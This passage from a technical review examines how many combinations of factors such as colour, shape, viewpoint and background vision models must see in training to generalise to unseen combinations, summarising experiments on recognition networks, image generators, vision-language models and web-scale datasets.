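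The second failure is a *shortcut bias*. In this task, a context signal determines which of two items the model should classify. In the version with the most combinations missing, the context alone predicted the right answer for two-thirds of the training data. Some kernel models relied on this shortcut and got every held-out case wrong. With fewer combinations missing, the context alone predicted the right answer for only nine-sixteenths of the data, and far more of the models succeeded. Coverage can therefore matter because it makes a misleading rule less useful, even if the correct rule was already learnable.

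Both failures also appeared in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on pairs of digits or small photographs. Their predicted sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error. On the context task, the networks scored below chance in the version with the most missing combinations and above chance in the other two. But the theory does not predict the size of these errors in deep networks, and Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other ways of learning could avoid the limits it describes.

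### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A sufficient condition guarantees success when it holds, while a necessary one must hold wherever success occurs. The results differ in this respect and in what they take for granted:

| Result | Kind of condition | What a trained network may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Uselis and colleagues, 2025 | Sufficient, if the training combinations connect all values | An exactly additive representation with independent vectors for the values |
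| Mahajan and colleagues | Sufficient, with no guarantee beyond the combinations it covers | Log-probabilities that are sums of one term per value, and a perfect fit to the training data |
| Wiedemer and colleagues | Sufficient | The correct composition function |
| Uselis and colleagues, 2026 | Necessary and sufficient for two-valued factors | Identical probabilities from every permitted training set |
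| Lippl and Stachenfeld | Necessary for kernel models: the answer must be a sum of terms seen in training | Fixed features whose similarity depends only on the number of shared components |

The sufficient conditions do not explain how a network would acquire the structure they assume. An ordinary classifier has no built-in composition function, and its training rewards correct labels whether or not its representation is additive. If a network must first train on most of the grid to develop an additive representation, then needing only two combinations per value does little to reduce the total data required. In the 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues, strongly additive representations emerged only when training covered more than about three-quarters of the combinations. A pretrained model could avoid needing this coverage on a new task if its earlier training had already made its features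 additive for the factors involved.

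## Training experiments that leave combinations out

A network that starts from random weights has no earlier training to make its features additive. If it can name a red star after training only on stars of other colors and red objects of other shapes, it must have learned to do so from those images. Several groups have tested this by building a grid of images with known factor values, training a network on some of the cells and testing it on the rest.

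### Naming two factors at once

Uselis and colleagues (2025) vary coverage most systematically. They choose *n* values for each of two factors, and in training each value appears with *k* values of the other factor, so coverage is *k*/*n*. With ten digits, ten colours and *k* = 4, the first digit appears in colours 1 to 4, the second in colours 2 to 5, and so on, wrapping around at the end. Other experiments pair the size of a rendered object with its hue, animals with backgrounds, and irregular shapes called FunnySprites with a second property. A ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, has to predict the value of both factors while other properties, such as position, vary freely.

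Networks generalised poorly on small grids even when training coverage was fairly high. With three values per factor and two partners for each value, training covers six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on those six, but their accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78 points, to about 22%, on the other three. That is worse than guessing among three digits, which suggests that the networks were using colour as a clue. Each colour had appeared in training with only two of the digits and was always tested with the third, so a network that used colour to narrow down the answer would rule out the right digit. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one factor. The drop was only 3 points for the orientation of the FunnySprites and 17 for the hue of the rendered objects. This would make sense if the network recognises the easier factor directly and uses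 it to guess the harder one.

In the test described earlier, where four times as many images did not help, each value had only one partner. More images also failed to help in two fairer tests. On MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, adding images of the same six combinations out of nine did not improve accuracy. On FunnySprites, where each value had 13 of its 14 possible partners, doubling the training set from 60,000 to 120,000 images lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on missing combinations from 66.0% to 57.3%. Adding more combinations did help. A ResNet-50 trained on 60,000 coloured digits had 66.0% accuracy on missing combinations at 40% coverage and 95.1% at 80%, within five points of its accuracy on familiar combinations.

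Across their datasets, Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

- Below about 10% coverage, accuracy on missing combinations was no better than chance. Even a probe that trained on every combination recovered the factors less than 80% of the time.
- Between about 25% and 75%, such a probe recovered both factors almost perfectly, but the network's own answers on missing combinations were only 60% to 80% correct. The features contained the digit and the colour, in a form that did not carry over to new pairings.
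- Above 75%, an additive approximation explained more than 80% of the variation in the features, and accuracy on missing combinations passed 90% on most datasets.

The FunnySprites were an exception, as the ResNet-50 reached only 80.1% on missing combinations even at 93% coverage. All these figures are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the test images to choose which saved version of each network to report. They did this deliberately, to measure the networks' best performance, but someone training a network for real use would not have images of the missing combinations to guide that choice.

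### Objects from new viewpoints

Uselis and colleagues test on the remaining cells, so their test set changes with coverage. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, avoided this by reserving the same test cells throughout, one in each row and column of the grid. Their networks had to identify both the object and the viewing direction. One grid contained photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions. Another contained rendered street scenes with five car models in five ranges of viewing angle, where the lighting varied and the cars were often partly hidden. They kept the total number of images constant as coverage rose, so each combination had fewer images.

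As coverage increased, accuracy on the reserved cells rose substantially and accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat. Both changes helped close the gap, so only part of its closing reflects better performance. Madan and colleagues checked that the improvement on reserved cells did not simply come from training views lying closer to the test views. The improvement is in a score that combines object and viewpoint recognition. Accuracy on either task alone sometimes dipped as coverage rose, which they attributed to the random choice of cells.

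They also compared a single network that predicts both factors with two separate networks, one for each factor. On familiar combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better. On missing combinations, the separate networks did much better across five network designs. Doubling the width of the shared network made almost no difference, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from having more neurons.

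Their explanation is *specialisation*, in which a neuron responds to one factor but not the other. They score it by combining selectivity and invariance. Selectivity is the difference between a neuron's average response to its preferred object and its average response to the others, divided by the sum of those two averages. Invariance is 1 minus the range of its responses to the preferred object across viewpoints. The specialisation score is the square root of selectivity times invariance. For example, a neuron that averages 0.9 for one car and 0.1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.8. If its response to that car varies between 0.8 and 1.0 as the view changes, its invariance is also 0.8, and so is its score. Both the scores and accuracy on the reserved cells rose with coverage and were higher in the separate networks.

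Specialisation is closely related to the additive representation. If every neuron responded to only one factor, each factor would change only its own set of features, so the representation would be additive and orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues had one network name both factors because they reasoned that sharing features would help it. If sharing hurts on missing combinations, as Madan and colleagues found, separate networks might need less coverage than the 75% figure suggests.

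### Questions about scenes with one pair missing

Visual question answering tests a similar ability in scenes with several objects. In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (2023), Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues used rendered scenes of blocks that differ in size, colour, material and shape. They made 29 training sets, each with up to 560,000 image-question pairs. Each set left out one pair of properties, such as "rubber cylinder", from both the images and the questions. They then compared accuracy on scenes and questions that involve the missing pair with accuracy on ordinary ones.

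As the training set grew, the models improved on both kinds of question, but the gap between the two kinds stopped shrinking. It levelled off at 5 to 6 points for LXMERT, a model that combines images and text, and at 6 to 8 points on simpler tests of whether a single pictured object matches a description.

The gap differed greatly between kinds of pair, which the averages don't show. Materials and shapes can combine in six ways, as can sizes and shapes. When one of those six was missing from training, the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. When the missing pair was one of 16 or 24, as with colours and shapes, the gap was typically close to zero. Colour might simply be an easy property, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also varied the number of colour–shape pairs in training between 4 and 24. The gap was again larger with fewer pairs.

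Each of the main training sets lacked only one pair, so coverage was high. Leaving out one of the six material-shape pairs gives 83%, and leaving out one of the 24 colour-shape pairs gives 96%. The missing pair is equally misleading in both cases, because if cyan cylinders are missing, cyan still appears with two of the three shapes, just as rubber does when rubber cylinders are missing. But seven other colours appear with all three shapes, compared with only one other material. The model therefore has much more evidence that colour is independent of shape than that material is, and it apparently applies this to cyan.

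These gaps are much smaller than the 78 points for coloured digits, but the tests are not equally demanding. A model asked for the colour of the rubber cylinder can often answer by finding any cylinder. In the simpler tests, a model that always answered "no" would score 75% on the missing pair. LXMERT also used a pretrained object detector, even when its other parts started from random weights, and the detector may already have separated shape from material.

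### Drawing combinations that were missing

Image generators do the reverse task, producing a picture from given factor values. Sethi and colleagues used them to separate the effect of coverage from that of the number of images per combination. They trained generators on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total, so each training combination had between 208 and 1,875 images. Higher coverage raised accuracy on the missing combinations at every dataset size, but more images per combination gave no consistent gain. With 24 training combinations and 10,000 images, the generators drew every missing combination correctly.

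Other pairs of factors were harder. Each percentage below is the accuracy for the weaker factor on combinations left out of training, and the first column shows results at the lowest of three coverage levels.

| Pair of factors | Weaker factor | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
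| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

These runs are a less clean test of coverage because the number of images increased with coverage. Actual coverage was also sometimes higher than the stated level, because Sethi and colleagues added combinations wherever a value would otherwise have been absent. For shape and count, the lowest actual level was 50%.

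The two failures at 75% coverage have specific causes that the high coverage did not fix. In the size and shape runs, the two factors interact because the same size setting covers a different area for a circle than for a triangle. Two-thirds of the size errors were triangles of one size that came out about 8% too large. In the shape and count runs, the objects should stand 2.5 pixels apart, but in 79% of the pictures they touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape.

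The number of training images starts to matter when scenes contain several objects. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on combinations left out of training improved as the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 images. The models had to draw a sphere and a cube in two requested colours, a requested number of spheres in one colour, or a coloured sphere at a requested angle from a brown one. Each task had a grid of 100 combinations, and the training sets covered between 20% and 100% of them.

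Accuracy on missing combinations fell as coverage did at every training set size, and neither more images nor longer training made up for the loss. Accuracy fell least for colours and most for angles. With half the combinations missing, most colour errors were between similar colours, such as purple and red, wrong counts were usually off by one, and angle errors had no clear pattern. Counting was unreliable even on familiar combinations, so some of the benefit of extra images probably came from learning to count at all.

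The order in which Jeong and colleagues remove combinations from the two-colour grid may exaggerate the losses at high coverage. They first remove those in which the sphere and the cube have the same colour. A generator with 90% coverage is therefore trained on no images of matching objects, and it may learn that the colours always differ.

The table below compares the studies, including *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025), which trained generators on four of the eight combinations of three two-valued factors.

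| Study | Task | Combinations in training | Result on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uselis and colleagues | Name digit and colour | 40%; 80% | 66.0%; 95.1% correct |
| Uselis and colleagues | Name two properties of FunnySprites | 93% | 80.1% correct |
| Madan and colleagues | Name object and viewpoint | At most 80% to 89%, depending on the grid | Accuracy rises with coverage |
| Berlot-Attwell and colleagues | Answer questions about blocks | 83%; 94% to 96% | 7 to 14 points below familiar pairs; about equal |
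| Sethi and colleagues | Draw a shape in a colour | 25%; 50%; 75% | 38.4%; 89.6%; 100% correct |
| Jeong and colleagues | Draw several objects | 20% to 90% | Accuracy falls with coverage, most for angles |
| Farid and colleagues | Draw three two-valued factors | 50% | Good for models with continuous outputs, poor for one with discrete outputs |

### Why networks need more than the theory does

If a model already had an additive representation of digit and colour, training on 19 well-chosen combinations of ten digits and ten colours would be enough for it to generalise to the rest. The ResNet-50 had to learn such a representation first, and after training on 40 combinations it still got a third of the missing ones wrong.

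Training on a few combinations does little to make the network represent colour and digit separately. When each colour appears with four of the ten digits, knowing the colour rules out six digits, so features that mix the two factors help with the training images. When each colour appears with eight digits, knowing the colour rules out only two, so these features help much less. This would be another case of the shortcut bias that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe, but none of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

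Theory and practice are much closer for generators. Sethi and colleagues trained generators on grids of different sizes, always with about 15,000 images. The fourth column below gives the smallest number of combinations that could connect all the values, which is the number of shapes plus the number of colours, minus one.

| Shapes × colours | Coverage | Combinations in training | Fewest that could connect all values | Missing combinations drawn correctly |
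|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 25% | 8 | 11 | 38.4% |
| 4 × 16 | 25% | 16 | 19 | 59.1% |
| 8 × 8 | 25% | 16 | 15 | 42.0% |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 32 | 23 | 100% |
| 4 × 8 | 50% | 16 | 11 | 89.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 50% | 32 | 15 | 100% |

In the first two rows, there are too few training combinations to connect the values. Each colour appears with only one shape, so a generator could draw the shape that goes with the colour, whatever shape was requested. In the third row, 16 combinations could connect all the values only if they happened to fall in almost exactly the right places. Wherever the number was well above the minimum, the generators got most or all of the missing combinations right. This pattern is only suggestive, because the fourth row comes from a single run and results for the smallest grid varied widely between runs.

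The generators of Farid and colleagues fit the same pattern. An additive representation of three two-valued factors has four independent quantities, and four training combinations were enough for the models with continuous outputs. The task may be easier for generators because they receive each factor value as a separate input, while a recognition network has to separate the factors from the pixels before it can recombine them.

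### A share of what?

The table above also shows that a fixed percentage is a poor guide. At 25% coverage, accuracy on missing combinations ranged from 38.4% to 100%, and the largest grid had the best result. Sethi and colleagues found that the average number of colours per shape predicted success somewhat better than coverage did, and every grid averaging six or more reached 100%. Uselis and colleagues found a similar pattern in recognition networks. When they added more values to each factor but kept the number of partners per value the same, accuracy on missing combinations rose even though coverage fell. The 75% figure therefore applies to their grids, and larger grids might need a smaller share.

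More factors could further reduce the share of combinations a model needs to see. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) describes training sets for visual question answering that contain 80%, 40% or 20% of all possible objects, where an object is one choice of value for every property. On Super-CLEVR, a set of scenes whose objects have many properties, models trained on these shares did as well on missing objects as on familiar ones, so the shares had to be lowered to 10%, 5% and 1% to make a useful test. The paper's explanation is that some of the properties matter little for answering the questions. Another reason may be that the larger training sets left few pairs of property values unseen. In the Ibrahim grid, a random 0.7% of the combinations contained almost every pair of values, so a fifth of a large grid can leave out very few.

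Most of these experiments vary only two factors, so each pair of values is also a full combination, and the results cannot show whether a network needs to see full combinations or only pairs. For the 13-parameter rendering program with ten values per parameter, three-quarters of all combinations would be 7.5 trillion, whereas 169 well-chosen combinations contain every pair. Even if a network needed thousands of images of each of those 169, the dataset would be feasible.

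Sethi and colleagues trained one generator on four factors at once, and it drew size, position, shape and colour correctly for every combination left out of training. However, its training set had 75% of a grid of 3,200 combinations, which includes every pair of factor values and nearly every triple many times. A decisive experiment would keep every pair in the training set while reducing the share of whole combinations until the network failed.

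### From grids to real scenes

The experiments set an easier task than ordinary photographs do, because every factor value appears in training, usually about equally often, and the unlabelled properties vary independently of the labelled ones. In ordinary photographs, many factors are linked at once, as when cows stand on grass and snow comes with grey light, and the rarest values may hardly appear. Learning to separate digit from colour in a balanced grid therefore does not show that a network could separate them when both also depend on the background.

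Complete, precise labels help too. Farid and colleagues randomly hid one in ten factor values from a generator during training, though the pictures still showed them. The generator then usually failed on some combinations missing from training, even when it received every value at test time. Replacing exact values with coarse categories, such as "red" for a range of hues, also made the results less reliable, and doing both was worst. Web captions are constantly both incomplete and coarse, since they name only a few things in a picture.

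The basic trend holds with some added realism, in photographs of toy vehicles, the MPI3D photographs and rendered street scenes. Jeong and colleagues repeated their test with ten kinds of object, including dogs, chairs and bicycles, at varying distances and often hiding one another. Accuracy again fell quickly as they left out more pairs, and the generators often drew only one of the two objects. But these experiments still use small grids of known factors. Madan and colleagues note that their recognition experiments leave other cases open, including symmetrical objects, objects that bend and images containing several objects.

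The experiments also provide little evidence about how many combinations a pretrained network would need. They start from random weights, which makes the effect of coverage visible, but few people now build vision systems that way.

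## Adding varied scenes to the training of pretrained models

Further training a pretrained network on deliberately varied scenes could take much less data than training a new one from scratch. The network already recognises many kinds of object, so the new images would only need to show how those objects look in unfamiliar conditions.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran an early and detailed test of this idea in 2022 with their rendered images. They first measured the robustness gaps of models trained on one usual value per factor. They then repeated the training with varied images, changing how many of the images, objects or classes showed the variation. The networks are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it varies the training data systematically.

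### How much of the data has to vary

In one set of runs, every object appeared with unusual values of factors such as pose and size in the same share of its images, and that share varied between runs from 5% to 95%. All the gaps narrowed as the share rose, but those for pose and size were still large at 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that at least half of the images must vary to close the gaps. Ordinary photo collections would rarely meet this condition, since people seldom photograph a car from below or a chair upside down.

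The task is harder when only some objects vary, because the model has to apply what it learned from them to other objects. The table shows the results for pose, averaged over the eleven fine-tuned models. The test objects were new in every row.

| Training objects shown in varied poses | Accuracy in the usual pose | Accuracy in varied poses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 32.7% | 50 |
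| 5% | 86.2% | 35.5% | 51 |
| 25% | 82.7% | 57.5% | 25 |
| 50% | 81.1% | 63.8% | 17 |
| 75% | 79.6% | 66.9% | 13 |
| 95% | 72.8% | 68.7% | 4 |

Varied training clearly helps, since accuracy on varied poses more than doubles. But the narrowing gap overstates the improvement between 50% and 95%, because 8 of the 13 points by which it shrinks come from falling accuracy on the usual pose. The usual-pose figures are rough, because they seem to rest on about one test image for each of the 54 classes. Even so, ten of the eleven models were less accurate on the usual pose at 95% than at 5%.

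Adding a little variation can also reduce accuracy. With no variation in training, the models recognised 76.4% of objects in unusual positions. Accuracy fell to 45.3% when 5% of the training objects varied in position, and was still below the original level, at 73.7%, when half of them did. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as overfitting. When only a few objects vary, they supply all the examples of unusual positions, so a network may memorise those objects instead of learning to ignore position.

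### Variation in only some classes

The benefit carried over least well from one class to another. In these runs, one factor varied for 27 of the 54 classes and kept its usual value for the other 27. After fine-tuning, the models scored about 50 points lower on the classes without variation than on the others. For lighting colour the gap was 49.7 points, so accuracy on the unvaried classes cannot have been much above 50%. Models trained without any variation had averaged 79.5% under unfamiliar lighting colours, so the extra data had made the models much worse on half of the classes.

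A shortcut could explain this. If chairs appear under green light in training and lamps never do, then green light is evidence against a lamp. A network that uses this evidence will reject the correct label for a lamp under green light, as networks seemed to do with coloured digits. Only classes very similar to one that had varied in training did better. Ibrahim and colleagues measured similarity by comparing word vectors for the class names, which is only a rough guide to how alike two objects look.

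If the benefit of varied training scenes does not transfer between classes, then object class is another factor in the grid, and a dataset has to show every class in varied poses, sizes and lighting. This is easy for 54 classes of rendered objects but hard for thousands of classes of real ones.

Varying one factor for half of the objects narrowed the gaps for the other factors by only 1 to 3 points on average. Pose gained the most from varying all the factors together, even though it had gained the least from variation in other single factors. This favours training on combinations over training on one factor at a time. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not compare familiar combinations with held-out ones, so their results do not show whether the models could handle new combinations.

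### Two retraining tests on vision-language models

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, examined similar failures in VLMs and whether retraining could fix them. Their benchmark, V2R-Bench, contains 428,000 images that vary in an object's position, size, orientation and surroundings, and its generator can produce every combination of the chosen values. In its two basic tasks, a model names an object, such as a panda or a plane, or states which of eight directions an arrow points in.

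The 21 models that Fan and colleagues tested did badly. When position varied, GPT-4o did best on both tasks, naming 31.5% of the objects and 78.2% of the arrow directions correctly. Seventeen of the models named fewer than 10% of the objects. Accuracy also fell as objects became smaller. For the LLaVA model they studied most closely, it was lowest when the object filled about 1% of the image.

A high robustness score on the benchmark does not imply high accuracy, because the score rewards consistency. One component is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's performance across the variations, so a model that is always wrong gets the maximum value for that component. Phi-3-Vision named only 1.8% of rotated objects correctly but had a robustness score of 100, the same as GPT-4o, which named 29.8% correctly.

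Fan and colleagues ran two retraining tests to find out whether the training data or the design of the models caused the poor robustness. In one, they added visual variations to a general dataset of images, instructions and answers, but robustness improved only slightly. They attribute this to too little data, since covering the variations exhaustively would take many more images.

In the other test, Fan and colleagues trained a model on part of their benchmark and tested it on the rest. The model became better at reading a point's coordinates and at other position and direction tasks, but it was no more robust to changes in position and orientation. It also remained poor at tracing a path through several points. They conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture rather than the data. In most of these models, a vision encoder cuts the image into patches, a small network called a *projector*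 converts the patch features into a form the language model can take, and the language model writes the answer. Fan and colleagues argue that errors build up across these steps.

### Whether a small run can tell data from architecture

These two tests cannot show whether any remaining fragility comes from limited retraining or from the architecture. Fan and colleagues do not report how many images they used, how long they trained or how much robustness changed. A model that is still fragile after a small retraining run may have seen too few combinations, trained for too few steps or had only some of its weights updated, but an architectural limit would cause the same failure.

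The two explanations predict different results for larger runs. A limit set by the architecture should remain however far coverage rises, so testing for one requires a series of runs with increasing coverage. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, would have concluded that varied data makes networks worse if they had stopped with 5% of the objects varying in position. With 95% varying, the same networks recognised 79.7% of objects in unusual positions, slightly more than with no variation.

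Accuracy on the retraining images would also help identify why a model fails. If the model cannot learn those images, the problem is probably its design or training procedure. If it learns them but fails on new variations, insufficient data coverage is the more likely cause.

The probe results are better evidence about architecture, and they differ between models. In LLaVA-1.5, a probe recovered the arrow's direction with 82.6% accuracy from the vision encoder's features, but with only 11.7% accuracy after the projector, which is about chance for eight directions. The design or the projector's training seems to have been at fault. In Qwen2-VL, whose encoder was trained together with the language model, the probe was 100% accurate both before and after the projector, yet the model answered questions about arrows correctly only 40% to 51% of the time. The direction apparently reached the language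 model but wasn't used, and further training might fix that without a new design.

These models are all several generations old now, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023. In the 2026 comparison, the three strongest closed models scored fewer than 5 points lower on real-world images of figures than on the clean figures. V2R-Bench therefore documents a weakness of early VLMs, but it does not show how much of that weakness better data could have removed.

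### More variety with the same number of images

A second study led by Madan, *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet* (2022), gives clearer evidence for varied data because it keeps the number of images fixed. Madan, Li and colleagues start from the observation that children see a few rooms and objects many times, in changing light and from many angles, while most internet photographs show a scene only once. They reconstructed 1,288 real indoor scenes as 3D models and rendered them with controlled changes in lighting, materials and viewpoint.

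The researchers divided each kind of change into five sets with no overlap. For materials, each set had 50 different surfaces, such as woods, fabrics and metals. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on images from one to four of the sets, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated the experiment with photographs of objects taken from many angles, using image processing to alter the lighting and materials.

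| Tested on new | Rendered rooms, one training set | Rendered rooms, four sets | Photographs, one set | Photographs, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Materials | 64% | 89% | 36% | 96% |
| Viewpoints | 63% | 73% | 46% | 75% |

The gains for materials are very large, and extra images cannot explain them. But they are gains on unseen materials, not on new combinations of familiar ones. Materials may improve more than viewpoints because their test values are closer to the training values. With 200 surfaces in training, a new kind of wood probably resembles one of them, whereas the training and test viewpoints come from separate ranges of camera angle. Madan and colleagues conclude that more variety is not enough to solve the viewpoint problem.

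Altering existing images did not work as well as adding varied scenes. Madan and colleagues rotated and cropped images from a single set and changed their contrast, which gave the network many more distinct pictures. The network still did worse on new lighting and materials than one trained on four sets. Changing colours and textures by style transfer was also a poor substitute for rendering objects in new materials.

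Training also had to vary the same factor that changed in the test. Networks handled new lighting best when they had trained on varied lighting, and the same was true of materials and viewpoints. In most cases, accuracy fell by 10% or more when a network trained on one kind of variety was tested on another. A team that collects images under varied lighting because it is easy should therefore not expect those images to solve its problems with camera angle.

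Madan and colleagues also argue that networks should see objects in their surroundings, but their evidence is mixed. A network with a second stream of layers, which takes in the whole room, scored 95% on new lighting and 83% on new materials, compared with 85% and 64% for a network that saw only the object. They describe both networks as trained on four sets, but the lower scores are identical to those of the object-only network trained on one. Compared with the object-only network's results with four sets, the two-stream network scored 1 point higher on lighting, 6 points lower on materials and 1 point lower on viewpoints.

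A test with blurred surroundings is more convincing. Strong blurring lowered the accuracy of their own two-stream network on new materials from 94% to 83%, so that network did use the surrounding room.

Madan and colleagues also trained their network from scratch on rendered rooms alone and tested it on real photographs. It scored 69%, while the best of the alternative methods scored 51%. The networks differed in design and training method as well as in data, so the gap cannot be attributed to variety alone. The photographs also showed rooms that the team had reconstructed for the rendered collection, so the result measures transfer from renderings to photographs, not to new rooms.

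### Mixing objects and backgrounds

In those rooms, objects stayed in their normal surroundings, which were a reliable clue, but surroundings become misleading when an object turns up somewhere unusual. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved objects from COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs, onto new natural backgrounds. Five object detectors, which locate and label objects, then missed 90% to 227% more objects. False alarms fell, so the detectors' main problem was overlooking objects rather than mislabelling them.

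Zlotnikov and colleagues found that every detector trained on images with altered surroundings did better, on both altered and unaltered photographs, than one trained on the original dataset alone. The extra training recovered only part of the lost performance.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, had less success with a similar method. They used ImageNet-BG, which consists of photographs with replaced backgrounds, and Spawrious, which has AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. For every training image, they pasted the object onto a background from a different class, which doubled the number of training images. They then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each dataset and tested it on changed backgrounds.

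| Test with changed backgrounds | Ordinary training | With object-background mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 41.7% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet-BG | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Spawrious, easy | 90.9% | 79.7% |
| Spawrious, medium | 79.5% | 49.2% |
| Spawrious, hard | 81.5% | 43.0% |

The Waterbirds result is impressive, but the task is unusually well suited to mixing. In this version of the training set, waterbirds appear only on water and landbirds only on land. Because there are only two classes, a background from the other class always supplies the missing combination, so the mixed dataset covers all four combinations, including the two in the test. The result shows that full coverage works when it is easy to achieve, but it does not show that partial coverage would be enough.

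Setpal and Liu suggest that in larger and more realistic tasks, mixing gives too weak a signal to stop a network from using the background. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of 38 points on the hard version of Spawrious. The network must also have learned something unhelpful from the pasted images. Traces of cutting and pasting are one possible cause, though Setpal and Liu did not test for this.

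A loss function that discourages use of the background raised all five scores without any mixed images, so the network's architecture was not what had limited them. Mixing also lowered accuracy on unchanged scenes, from 98.7% to 96.0% on Waterbirds and from 82.9% to 80.4% on ImageNet.

### Composing whole scenes from separate objects

There is good evidence that traces of pasting matter. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Object Compositions for Scalable and Accurate Learning*, built training images entirely from artificial objects. An image generator produced 20 million pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, and another model cut the objects out. Huang and colleagues then placed 5 to 20 objects in each scene, choosing depth and position independently of the kind of object, so that cars, for example, did not always appear large and near the bottom. A third model filled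 in a background and adjusted the lighting, and a final step blended the original objects back in to restore details and colours.

They tested the parts of this method by training a segmentation model, which outlines each object, from scratch on 10,000 composed images. They scored it on real photographs by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The lighting and blending steps, which make the images look more natural, raised the score from 6.3 to 12.8. Placing objects independently, which breaks the links between objects and their usual positions, helped less. The model scored 10.0 with independent placement and 8.6 with layouts copied from COCO.

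The main experiments continued training a pretrained detector. LVIS is a set of photographs with labels for many rare kinds of object, and ODinW-35 is a collection of 35 specialised detection tasks. All scores are average precision.

| Training data | LVIS, all objects | LVIS, rare objects | LVIS, frequent objects | ODinW-35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million real examples | 20.1 | 10.1 | 29.9 | 20.3 |
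| The same plus 50,000 composed images | 29.8 | 23.5 | 35.9 | 20.5 |
| The same plus 400,000 composed images | 31.4 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 21.2 |
| 21.6 million examples, none composed | 31.9 | 23.6 | 40.5 | 23.2 |
| The same plus 100,000 composed images | 33.2 | 29.8 | 38.3 | 23.1 |

The first 50,000 composed images raised the overall LVIS score by 9.7 points, more than the 7.0 points from 20 million web images that a model had labelled automatically. The next 350,000 images added only 1.6 points. It is unclear how much of the gain came from new combinations, because the composed images also introduced many new kinds of object and more examples of rare ones. The tests use ordinary photographs, so they measure general accuracy rather than the robustness gap.

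Another test by Huang and colleagues is closer to the question of combinations. A detector has to find one object among several of the same kind, such as the charcoal-grey cat in a group of cats, so it must use the colour as well as the word "cat". They composed 100,000 images that each showed several objects of one kind with different colours, shapes or subtypes. After training on these, the detector gave its highest score to the right object in 90% of the test images. Adding much larger general datasets improved this figure only slightly, so the choice of scenes mattered more than their number. However, the test has only about 100 images.

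Composed images helped most where real data were scarce. A segmentation model gained 6.6 points when trained with only 1% of the COCO photographs, and about 3 points when it had more. In the last two rows of the table, the composed images raised the LVIS score for rare objects by 6.2 points but lowered it for frequent ones by 2.2, and they made practically no difference on ODinW-35. The overall LVIS score still rose because it gives every object category the same weight, however rare. Someone who mainly needs to detect common objects could get a worse detector.

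## What web-scale training data cover

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which combinations a model trained on, but nobody chooses them for a web-scale dataset. LAION-400M, for example, is a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, which its makers modelled on the undisclosed training data for OpenAI's CLIP. A dataset this large may cover the combinations a model needs without planning, or it may mostly repeat the same common scenes.

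### Counting pairs of words

Uselis and colleagues (2025) checked which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M. Most cells in their grid of adjective-noun pairs are empty, and plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occur. The researchers expect most combinations to stay under-represented however large a dataset grows.

Some empty cells don't matter because the adjective and noun make no sense together. One part of the grid, for example, crosses four nouns (seat, apple, bed and cheese) with four adjectives (tiny, liquid, melted and electric), which produces pairs such as "electric cheese". Coverage of the sensible pairs is therefore probably higher than coverage of the whole grid, but nobody knows by how much.

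An empty cell also doesn't show that the images lack the pair, because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. A photo of a doll's house with a tiny seat may have the caption "Emma's birthday present". A cell can also be filled when the images lack the pair, since "tiny kitten on a seat" contains both words but describes no tiny seat. Captions almost never mention camera height or light direction, so we can learn almost nothing about coverage of viewpoint or lighting from word counts.

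In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how often captions and images disagree. They searched captions for 4,029 concepts and used a tagging program to find the same concepts in the images. The caption and image shared none of these concepts in 5.3% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36.5% of pairs in YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo site Flickr. These figures count only complete mismatches, and partial ones, such as a caption that names the dog in a photo but not the sofa, are surely far more common.

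A rough calculation shows how much a dataset the size of LAION-400M could cover at best. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found 21,718 words that each occur more than 10,000 times in its captions. These words form about 236 million possible pairs and 1.7 trillion possible triples. If each of the 400 million captions contained ten different words from this set, it would have 45 pairs and 120 triples. The dataset would then hold 18 billion pairs, an average of 76 occurrences of each possible pair, but only 48 billion triples, less than 3% of the possible ones even if none repeated.

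### Frequency and accuracy

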